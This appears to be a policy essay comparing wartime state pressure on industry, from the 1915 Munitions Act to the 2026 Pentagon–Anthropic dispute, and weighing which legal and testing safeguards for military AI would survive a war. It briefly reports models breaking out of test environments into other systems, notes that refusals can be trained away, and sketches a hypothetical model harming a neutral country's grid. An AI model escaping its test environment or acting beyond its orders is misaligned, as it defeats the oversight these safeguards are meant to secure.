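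The war may also have mattered in the disagreement over notice. The 2018 Act requires an agency to warn a supplier and hear its reply before acting, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Lin, applying the Constitution's guarantee of due process, found no such urgency, because the Pentagon itself decided when to install new versions of Claude. The formal determination of 3 March did not reach the company until 19 March, ten days after it had sued, according to its brief to the appeals court (Anthropic (2026)). The majority thought the Pentagon had given prompt notice and then a fair chance to object. Hegseth signed the determination three days into the war, which probably made his claim of urgency easier to accept.

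Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic. Retired senior officers and former service secretaries filed a brief supporting the company, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had also backed Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling leaves other contractors unsure what might make them a supply chain risk.

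On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The petition also cites the conflict with Lin's decision. The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and they may not include one about a supplier of military technology in wartime.

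## What the cases share, where they differ, and which limits held

In six of the seven cases, a setback came before at least some of the state's demands. The exception is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

| Case | Setback | Demand | Means | Safeguard overridden | Buffer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1915 | Shell shortage, then failed attacks | More shells and TNT | Munitions of War Act; pressure on Brunner Mond | Safety of Silvertown's residents; union working rules | Strikes; written promise to unions | Output rose from 6 million shells to 45 million in a year; 73 people died at Silvertown |
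| Poison gas, 1915 to 1945 | Stalemate in 1914; threat of invasion in 1940 | A weapon against trenches, later against landings | Willing scientists and firms | Hague declaration of 1899 | Geneva Protocol; fear of retaliation; reluctant officers | Both sides used gas in the first war; Britain and Germany withheld it from battle in the second |
| United States, 1940 to 1946 | Fall of France; Pearl Harbor | Radar, aircraft, vaccine, atomic bomb | Research contracts; production orders | Precautions with donors' serum | Civilian research office; Truman Committee | Radar and penicillin; 49,233 hospital admissions for hepatitis; two atomic attacks |
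| Korea and Vietnam | Retreats of 1950; no single defeat in Vietnam | Steel, weapons, herbicide | Defense Production Act; seizure of steel mills | Proper review of the herbicide's dangers | Supreme Court; expiry dates | Truman gave the mills back; herbicide makers obeyed, and veterans sued them |
| Ukraine since 2022 | Invasion; failed counteroffensive; shell shortage | Drones that work despite jamming | Grants, purchases, quick approval | Full peacetime trials | SpaceX's limits near Crimea; certification | Millions of drones a year, of uneven quality |
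| Israel since 2023 | Attack of 7 October | Computing power, translation, targets | Purchases from existing suppliers | Two-source rule for targets; Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance | Leaks and press reports | Microsoft cut off some services after almost two years |
| United States, 2026 | None before the demand | "Any lawful use" of Claude | Threats; exclusion | Anthropic's two limits, which the Pentagon avoided by changing suppliers | Two courts | One court struck down a designation, and another upheld a second one |

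### How much the setbacks changed

China's attack in late 1950 is the clearest example of a setback causing a demand. Truman had held the powers of the Defense Production Act since September but barely used them until his army was in retreat. Pearl Harbor had a similar effect on the car industry, which Roosevelt could already have forced to put military orders first. But it also took the country from peace to war, so the effect of the defeat can't be separated from the effect of fighting. Germany's use of chlorine also looks like a direct result of a setback, because its army asked for a lethal gas only after the front had stopped moving and shells had run short.

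More often, the setback sped up something already under way. The shell shortage caused Britain's demand for shells, but ministers had wanted to relax union rules months before the failed attacks of spring 1915. Those failures helped turn a voluntary agreement into an Act with fines. Vannevar Bush's research committee might well have been created eventually, but with France collapsing he got it approved in about ten minutes. Ukraine's drone production was rising fast before its shells ran out. Israel's army was buying commercial AI and building its archive of phone calls before 7 October, though its use of AI then rose sevenfold within a month.

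Leaders sometimes used setbacks, or the threat of them, mainly as arguments. Sir John French blamed a shortage of shells for failed attacks that had other faults. In 1952 Truman's defense secretary warned that losing steel would endanger the troops, and the army then got through a seven-week strike. The compulsory orders for Agent Orange came about because the military needed more than the industry could produce, not because of a defeat. The demand on Anthropic came months before the war with Iran, though the war later strengthened the government's position in court. Competition with rival states explains that demand, and the start of the atomic bomb project, better than any defeat does.

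Setbacks therefore changed how hard states pushed more reliably than they changed what states wanted.

### The wars that are missing

All seven cases involve a demand for technology, so they cannot show how often a setback leads to one. Many defeated governments ask their industries for nothing. After losing the garrison at Dien Bien Phu in May 1954, France changed its prime minister and agreed to a ceasefire in July. Argentina's president lost office within days of the surrender in the Falklands in 1982. Armenia barely changed its air defences after 2016. Including such wars would weaken the link between setbacks and demands on civilian firms, though nobody knows by how much.

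The sample also leaves out firms that agreed quietly. We know about Silvertown because it exploded, about Israel's use of the cloud because people leaked documents, and about Anthropic because it refused in public and sued. Refusal is therefore probably rarer than it looks here. Limits so effective that no minister challenged them are missing as well.

### Courts

American courts have restrained wartime presidents mainly when Congress had already set a procedure and the president ignored it. The steel companies won in 1952 because Truman had used none of the three laws available to him. A company that receives a valid priority order under the Defense Production Act has a much weaker case, because Congress has already authorized such orders.

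One part of the Anthropic litigation followed the same pattern. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, government lawyers did not defend Hegseth's order barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic, and they conceded that no law allowed it. The designation under the 2018 supply chain act was harder to challenge because Congress had given the secretary some power to exclude suppliers, and the judges had to decide how much.

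CCIA reports that the appeals court majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive, so the judges considered only what Anthropic did. Judge Henderson applied the same rules of interpretation but concluded that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She pointed out that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk just by being willing and able to enforce a limit that the department finds unreasonable. A loosely worded law therefore gives a firm little protection, even if judges follow it faithfully.

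Winning in court may also change little at first. Before Judge Lin blocked Hegseth's order in March, several law firms had suggested that contractors rethink their dealings with Anthropic. After her August ruling, Emil Michael announced that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right, because the designation under the 2018 Act still stood.

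### Do judges defer more in wartime?

Most American lawyers believe they do. The usual example is *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the Supreme Court upheld an order excluding Japanese Americans from the Pacific coast. *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein, Ho and colleagues, 2005) was the first large-scale test of this belief. It covers all 3,344 cases about rights and liberties that the Court decided in its 1941 to 2001 terms, 23 percent of them while the country was fighting in the Second World War, Korea, Vietnam, the Gulf or Afghanistan.

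They could not rerun history without the wars, so they matched wartime cases with similar peacetime ones. *The Effect of War on the Supreme Court*, their own summary, lists the main things they matched:

- how liberal or conservative the Court was
- whether the case had national importance
- how the lower court had ruled
- the year of the decision

They attributed the remaining difference in outcomes to the war.

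In cases unrelated to the war, people claiming a right were about ten percentage points less likely to win while the war was going on. This is a large effect, because such claimants have won about half their cases since 1953. It appeared in every term of the Second World War but was small during Vietnam. In another 62 cases that grew out of a war, including disputes over the draft, protests and property taken by the military, Epstein and colleagues found no detectable difference between decisions made during the war and those made after it.

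They suggest that, in cases about the war itself, justices stop weighing liberty against security and ask whether Congress authorised the government's actions. Issacharoff and Pildes had reached a similar view in *Between Civil Libertarianism and Executive Unilateralism* by studying the history of such rulings. According to NYU Law's summary, they concluded that justices had checked wartime presidents more often than conservatives recognise, but not by enforcing individual rights.

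The finding about war-related cases is the less secure of the two, because 62 cases may be too few to reveal a moderate effect. Judges may also keep deferring after a war to decisions that officials made during it, which would make wartime and postwar rulings look alike. Other political scientists found that, in cases from 1933 to 2007 in which the federal government was a party, justices were about 8 points more likely to side with the president during major wars. The effect may also be brief. Levey (2013) found that the Court became more conservative on civil liberties and criminal appeals after the attacks of September 2001, but only for two terms.

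Epstein and colleagues compared war with peace, not defeat with victory, so their results cannot show whether setbacks make judges more deferential. *Korematsu* suggests that judges can defer without a setback, since the Court ruled in December 1944, when Japan was clearly losing.

The Anthropic decisions come from lower courts and are too few to confirm or refute the study. The appeals court's September ruling is roughly what Epstein and colleagues would expect, since it depended largely on what Congress had authorised. In its April order refusing to suspend the designation, the same court relied much more directly on the war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the judges' view that a suspension would make the military prolong its dealings with an "unwanted vendor" during a conflict. Judges have to weigh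 the public interest in such a request, so the war was relevant. But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that Anthropic told the court the Pentagon itself was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

Lin's ruling goes against the pattern because she upheld Anthropic's claims based on individual rights, to free speech and due process, and rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. On due process she relied partly on a decision the appeals court in Washington had issued nine days earlier, about the Pentagon's listing of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, as a "Chinese military company". Lin read that decision as requiring the government to warn a company and hear its reply before attaching such a label, unless it can show a specific need for haste. In September the appeals court accepted notice after the fact for Anthropic,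 under a law with an exception for urgent cases, so Anthropic received less warning than Lin thought the law required for Hesai.

### Expiry dates and civilian agencies

Expiry dates worked when the war was over and opponents of the controls had enough influence to end them. British unions wanted their old working rules back in 1919, and American business wanted price controls gone in 1953. An expiry date fails if the state can find the same power in other laws, as President George H. W. Bush did in 1991 when he recreated the lapsed priority system. It also doesn't protect people from harm while the power lasts. The Munitions of War Act was temporary, but it was still in force when the Silvertown works blew up.

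A civilian agency can protect scientists from an army if it has its own money and direct access to the head of government. Vannevar Bush's research office had both, so its contractors could choose their own methods. Fritz Haber's institute in Berlin had no such protector, and the army took it over in 1917. The American arrangement lasted only while the work was research, and the army took charge of the atomic project when it moved on to building a weapon. Civilian control alone is not enough. Civilians ran the Ministry of Munitions, but their job was to produce shells, and they kept Silvertown open.

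### Retaliation, liability and testing

Fear of retaliation restrained Britain and Germany in the Second World War because each could quickly hurt the other in the same way, and because the Geneva Protocol made a violation obvious. It did not protect Ethiopia, China or, in August 1945, Japan, none of which could reply in kind. It protects people only when another power can strike back on their behalf, so it did not protect the neighbours of a munitions factory and would not protect citizens from surveillance by their own government.

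Liability came too late to change the wartime decisions, because veterans did not begin to sue over Agent Orange until about ten years after the first compulsory orders. Liability can restrain a firm only if its managers expect, when they accept an order, to pay damages later. The contractor defence removes much of that expectation unless the firm hides a danger.

Independent testing worked when the testers had no production target and could get results before the product did most of its harm. Truman's investigators had no production target when they examined aircraft engines. Testing of the yellow fever vaccine could not give results in time because the hepatitis it caused took months to appear.

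Testing can also protect a supplier. The Pentagon tests each version of Claude on the kinds of tasks it has in mind, which helped Anthropic's case before Lin. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss sabotage, and it did not claim that its own audit had found any. But such tests are meant to help commanders judge whether a model works, and they may reveal little about the danger to anyone else.

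### Exposure and refusal

Publicity worked when outsiders got evidence while the practice was still going on and somebody who could stop it had to answer for it. Both conditions held for Microsoft in 2025. After Silvertown, censorship and a secret report kept the public from learning enough to object. In 1943 Truman himself stopped asking about the plutonium plant. Publicity can also increase the pressure on civilians. The newspapers that exposed the shell shortage in May 1915 helped bring in the Munitions of War Act, and Lin concluded that officials punished Anthropic because it had criticised them in public.

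Refusals worked when the people refusing still controlled what the state wanted and the state could not quickly get it elsewhere. The companies that rejected Bush's patent terms in 1940 got better ones, and the 200,000 Welsh miners who struck in 1915 got most of what they wanted. SpaceX could keep Starlink out of the attack on Sevastopol because it controlled the satellites. The Chicago scientists who objected to using the bomb had no such control, because they had already handed over the plutonium process.

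Most other refusals did not stop the work because a rival could supply the same thing. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. After Microsoft cut off the Israeli ministry, the ministry planned to move its data to a competing cloud, according to press reports. Chinese drones still reached Ukraine through third countries after DJI suspended its business there. Google fired about 50 protesting employees and carried on. Such a refusal still keeps the person or firm out of work they think is wrong, which mattered to Rotblat and to Anthropic.

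The state has more reason to compel a firm that has no rivals. When herbicide was scarce, the government threatened Thompson with the Defense Production Act. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the same law, but also told the company he had many other suppliers to choose from. Anthropic's competitors probably made compulsion less likely, but they also made its refusal less effective.

### Do buffers cost lives?

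A safeguard that delays a useful weapon can also lead to deaths. The appeals court majority applied this argument to AI, warning that constrained models might end up "causing important military operations to fail", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on. He wrote for the America First Policy Institute, which former Trump officials founded.

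The known facts about Claude give this argument limited support so far. Lin treated it as undisputed that government customers had given Anthropic only positive feedback about the model's performance, apart from the disagreement over terms. The best-known refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, did not involve combat.

Delay probably led to deaths in Iraq, where marines waited more than two years for the Pentagon to act on their request for mine-resistant vehicles. But no court, safety rule or reluctant supplier caused that delay. The British War Office was similarly slow to get shells from its contractors in 1914, and Ukraine's senior command blocked a plan to concentrate its best drone units. The clearest example of a formal check slowing supply is Ukraine's certification rule, which held up drones for troops under attack. The government later found a quicker way to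 buy from approved manufacturers, so it could speed up supply without giving up checks entirely.

Skipping a safeguard sometimes weakened the army itself. The contaminated vaccine hospitalized tens of thousands of American soldiers, and the laboratory then removed the cause within months. Britain kept making shells after it finally regulated TNT as an explosive.

Silvertown is harder to judge. The plant purified about 70 tons of TNT a week, enough for roughly 350 tons of shell filling in the usual mixture with ammonium nitrate. Closing it in late 1915 might well have led to more soldiers' deaths. Once the safer plant at Gadbrook was running, probably in 1916, the case for keeping Silvertown open was much weaker, though closing it would still have deprived the army of some TNT.

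Deaths caused by haste are easier to count than deaths caused by delay, because the victims of an explosion can be identified, but nobody can identify the soldiers who would have lived if a weapon had arrived sooner. The people who bear the risk may also differ from those who benefit. Most of the people killed at Silvertown were local residents who had no part in the work, whereas the marines in Iraq would have ridden in the vehicles themselves. Delay does the most harm when the technology is old and the military only needs more of it, as with the V-shaped hull. Delay is easier to justify when the technology is new and its dangers take time to appear, provided that somebody uses the time to look for them.

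## How a wartime demand could override an AI developer's safety commitments

A government at war could undo much of AI developers' safety commitments without seizing a company or passing a law. Usage policies are the easiest to remove because they are contract terms that a customer can refuse. If several developers make good models, the government can buy from one that accepts its terms, as the Pentagon did in 2026.

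President Trump has since extended the threat of exclusion to companies in general. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or alter AI the armed forces depend on without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with this policy. Exceptions can last no more than a year. A developer that insists on its own limits may now lose its national security business even without being labelled a supply chain risk.

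Developers would be much harder to replace if they all refused the same demand, but competitors who agree on terms of sale risk breaking antitrust law. In practice each has to decide alone, knowing that another may accept.

### The same model on different terms

A government needs to compel a developer only when it cannot get a comparable model elsewhere, and the United States would probably use the Defense Production Act to do so. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein analysed that possibility in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), the day after Hegseth threatened to use the Act.

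He separates two powers in Title I. The first is the priority order, which would require an AI developer to answer the military's requests before those of other customers. Agencies already use priority orders for software, and they were not at issue in the Anthropic dispute. Under the second power, the president can make a firm accept a contract and can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Courts have had little chance to decide the limits of the allocation power.

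A government demand for Claude without its contract limits would test the second power. The government would argue that it was ordering the same product on different terms, since the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves) would not change. Anthropic would reply that the limits are part of the service and that it sells Claude to no one without them, so the order is for a product it does not make.

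The exceptions for goods a firm does not supply and for buyers who reject its usual terms give Anthropic some help. But both apply only if the Commerce Department has not directed otherwise, and the Act's wording about conditions is very broad. Rozenshtein thinks the allocation power tilts the question towards the government, though he quotes another lawyer, Charlie Bullock, who thinks neither side has a "slam dunk". A developer that had already accepted "all lawful uses" would have an even weaker argument, since it could hardly claim that it did not sell a model on those terms.

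### A model trained again

Trained refusals stay in the model whatever the contract allows. To remove them, the government would have to make the developer retrain the model. Rozenshtein thinks this would be harder to compel because a retrained model looks much more like a new product.

The Act does not clearly allow the government to order a product that a firm does not already make, though federal agencies including FEMA have claimed that it does. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, thinks Congress would have needed to state such a power plainly. Courts have also become sceptical of officials who claim vast powers from vague laws, and this scepticism featured in the Supreme Court's ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs.

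The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law about court orders, whereas the Defense Production Act explicitly allows compulsion. The government could also point out that the Defense Production Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology.

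A developer could also argue that its training choices are speech, and that the First Amendment stops the government from making it express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far the principle goes. It is unclear whether it covers training a language model.

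*The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, by the lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), argues that a model without its safety training would be a fundamentally different and less predictable system. If so, the army would have its own reason not to want one. The paper probably overstates the difference. Anthropic has already made Claude Gov, a version for national security agencies that refuses less than the commercial one, and researchers have removed most refusals from openly available models with a small amount of extra training. Claude Gov also creates a legal difficulty for Anthropic, which will find it harder to call another special version a new product.

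A government that held the weights could try to do the retraining itself. The Act's requisition power has lapsed, and no court has decided whether the separate power to take over a plant that refuses military orders covers a model. The government would also need engineers who knew the model well, and they could resign unless it revived something like the leaving certificates that restricted British munitions workers from changing jobs in 1915.

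### Monitoring and testing

Most monitoring ends once a military customer runs the model on its own systems. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes in *The Trump Administration Is Trying To Make an Example* (2026) that the use of Claude in the Maduro raid became a public issue only after someone leaked it.

OpenAI kept control of the classifiers that screen the Pentagon's requests. Blocking an answer prevents use of the model, so this arrangement complies with Trump's June memorandum only if the government has approved what the classifiers block. The Pentagon could withdraw that approval during a war. OpenAI could then refuse to run the model without the classifiers, as long as the model stays on computers OpenAI controls.

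Testing before release is even more exposed, because a government can weaken it without ordering anyone to skip it. Hegseth's January strategy (Department of War, 2026) calls for the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. He listed the department's own testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not written into law. A developer that spent three extra months on testing would therefore be at a disadvantage even if nobody asked it to hurry.

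The federal government's review of new models would not slow a wartime release much. Under an order Trump signed on 2 June, developers can choose to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework behind the review. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models.

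If the government formally ordered early delivery, the rules on priority orders would let a developer offer a later date. The developer could protect its safety testing by including time for it in that date, much as a shipyard would include time for sea trials. The Commerce Department might disagree, but it would have to argue that testing was not part of making the product.

The Act gives the president a clearer legal power to hurry a model into military service than to delay its release. An article in Lawfare, a website on national security law, calls the Act an unlikely basis for making developers submit their models for review.

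### When a threat is enough

Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change what Anthropic did. Disobeying a formal order is a crime, so Anthropic would probably have complied under protest and asked a judge to suspend the order. Judges can do that within days, but by then a company may already have handed over what it wanted to protect. Baker similarly says that potential authority under the Act can be "sufficient leverage" without anyone invoking it.

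The evidence that such threats work is mixed. Hegseth's threat did not change Anthropic's position, and its main competitors had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before he made it. But the Thompson company took on Agent Orange contracts in the 1960s after a similar threat. A small firm with one plant and no public reputation is easier to frighten than a company with millions of customers. A threat would also be more convincing after a defeat, when judges and the public would be less likely to side with the developer.

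### Promises that changed without compulsion

Developers have loosened several commitments without being compelled to. OpenAI's usage policies explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed that phrase but kept a ban on using its models to develop or use weapons. A spokesman said the company wanted simple rules that applied everywhere and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. By the end of 2024, OpenAI was working with the arms company Anduril on defences against drones.

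In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against its work on Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. Project Maven had continued after Google withdrew, and Palantir took it on.

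Safety frameworks have changed for similar reasons. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones, although it promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than that rival. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic published the revision in the same week as Hegseth's ultimatum, but that dispute was about its usage policy, and no public evidence links the two.

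These companies gave competition or the value of working with governments as their reasons, and none cited a military setback. This supports the view that competition matters more than setbacks. The war in Ukraine may have made military work more respectable, but the companies also wanted the sales.

Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival company does so could matter a great deal in a war, because the developer could easily apply the same reasoning to an enemy state without breaking its framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, but it does not stop them from weakening those frameworks.

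### A hypothetical defeat near Taiwan

In this hypothetical scenario, China blockades Taiwan and American forces try to break the blockade. In the first ten days, Chinese missiles sink two large warships and wreck air bases in Japan and Guam. The president's advisers believe the United States could lose the war within months.

In the first month after a defeat, the armed forces ask the AI companies they already use for more capacity and engineers, as Israel's army did after October 2023. The companies agree, partly from patriotism. Some commanders blame the defeat on slow targeting software, much as Sir John French blamed a shortage of shells in 1915. Both explanations may be true, but they are also easier for a commander to admit than a bad plan.

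The war also cuts off the supply of chips, because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones used to train and run frontier models. In the second month the government starts to allocate computing power, as it allocated metals in 1951, and favours developers that do military work. A company that depends on the government for computing power has little more freedom to refuse than the herbicide plant in Newark had.

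In the third month, one developer finishes training a model that is much better than its predecessors at finding flaws in software. The developer's safety framework calls for ten weeks of tests, but Chinese hackers have just disrupted several American ports, and Cyber Command wants the model now. The company gives it to the military after two weeks, reasoning that giving access to a few cleared users is safer than releasing it to the public and that California's law exempts lawful federal work. The National Security Agency could earlier use Mythos Preview while the public could not. The Pentagon similarly overlapped testing and delivery when it bought mine-resistant vehicles.

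The Pentagon then asks the same company for a version of its model that will not refuse orders to attack power grids. The company's managers hesitate because hospitals depend on the grids. An official mentions the Defense Production Act, and a rival offers to do the work. The company trains the new version, as Thompson made herbicide after a similar threat. Its lawyers have read about Thompson, so they ask the government to promise in writing to cover any damages.

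In the fifth month, the new version misreads an instruction and shuts down a neutral country's electricity supply. The full tests might have caught the fault. The developer cannot see the logs, and the government classifies the incident for fear of helping the enemy, as British ministers did after Silvertown. Other units keep using the model. Some of the company's researchers suspect what happened, but they could go to prison for describing it.

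By the sixth month the front has stabilised. The two-week test is now normal for military versions, and a competitor has started using it for commercial ones too. The court has not yet issued its first ruling in a lawsuit by employees. The president has allocated chips but has not issued a compulsory order to any AI developer.

The weakest step in the hypothetical is the first, in which leaders decide that better AI would help. The shortage of interceptors in the Iran war led to no such decision, and a country that had lost ships might mainly want more missiles. Leaders would more plausibly demand the hacking model, since cyber operations depend directly on the quality of the AI. Some developers might also refuse, as Anthropic did, but only one capable developer has to agree.

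### Reasons for restraint

Commanders have strong reasons to want tested models, since a model that fails in combat can kill their own troops. In the June memorandum, Trump required military AI to be reliable and controllable and gave officials 120 days to draw up standard testing methods. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads this and the order on voluntary review as a move towards caution. The privacy group EPIC took the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

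Both readings have some basis. The White House memorandum calls for more assurance that a model will work and follow instructions, and gives its supplier less control over how the military uses it. In the hypothetical, an army might well reject a model that crashed but would have less reason to test whether it could harm a neutral country's hospitals.

Governments also hold developers back. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request until officials approved a broad launch in July. In a later article, the Center for American Progress doubted that this was entirely voluntary, since the administration had just used export controls against Anthropic. In early December *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. On 5 December the two companies said they had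 restricted access to their findings, but announced no pause.

The broadest attempt at restraint is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. It followed several incidents in which models broke out of test environments and got into other systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

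1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Amodei called it only "a start". In December the companies agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is a vice chair of the task force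 that agreed on the dates.

Outside auditors could help in a war because someone other than the managers would know if a test had been cut short. But they could not stop the release, and they might lack the clearance to examine a military version. Officials who fear an enemy may also keep a dangerous model from the public while rushing it to their own hackers, as happens in the hypothetical.

### Which safeguards would last?

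Statutory limits on military AI would be stronger than anything a developer can put in a contract. They bind every supplier, so the government cannot avoid them by switching to a competitor. Hegseth's board can waive only requirements that are not in a statute, and a president who ignores a statute is in the same legal position as Truman when he lost the steel case. Rozenshtein thinks the Anthropic dispute happened because Congress had set no such rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* also argues that Congress should set the limits.

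Writing the law would be difficult because people do not agree on what an autonomous weapon is, as Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A vague ban would leave judges to guess what it meant, as they had to with "manipulate" in the Anthropic case. Congress can also repeal a limit quickly after a defeat, although it would have to do so in public.

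A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026 would let the president use Title I of the Defense Production Act only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill (US House of Representatives, 2026) would also limit control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, with an extension of up to 180 days if the president reports to Congress. These limits might have made it harder to threaten Anthropic in peacetime, but they would do little in a war over Taiwan because the president would declare an emergency on the first day.

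A more useful change would be to state in the Act whether the government can order a firm to remove a product's safety features. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, the senior Democrats on the panels that oversee the Act, objected to that use in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*. Judging by its published summary, the bill would leave the question open.

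Tests that nobody can waive would address the third month of the hypothetical. A statute would have to require them, because a president can rewrite his own memorandum, and the June memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. The list of tests should be short, or commanders and developers will look for ways around it, as Ukrainian officials and firms might have done if the government had not simplified its drone certification. The best candidates are tests for dangers that appear late or cannot be undone, such as help with biological weapons or a hacking tool that its operators cannot stop. An army could test for ordinary faults while using the model on a small scale, since those faults would show up quickly.

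Agreed emergency procedures would cover everything else. The government and developers would agree in peacetime on who may shorten a test, for how long, and on whose written order. The order could expire after 90 days, be sent to the outside auditor and a congressional committee, and commit the government to pay for any resulting harm. The developer would have to complete the remaining testing while the model was in use. The written promise to British unions in 1915 worked in a similar way.

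Such a procedure would give commanders something they could plan around, in place of the telephone call that Anthropic reportedly suggested to the Pentagon. Its main danger is that having emergency powers ready makes emergencies more likely, as Justice Jackson warned in 1952. Officials might use the short test whenever a model was late. Limiting the number of uses a year, or requiring Congress to approve any renewal, would make that harder.

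Legal limits and compulsory tests therefore make the most sense for the few gravest risks, while emergency procedures are better suited to the rest. Congress has an early chance to write both kinds of rule when it renews the Defense Production Act. Phillips reported that the Act's powers are due to expire in December 2026.
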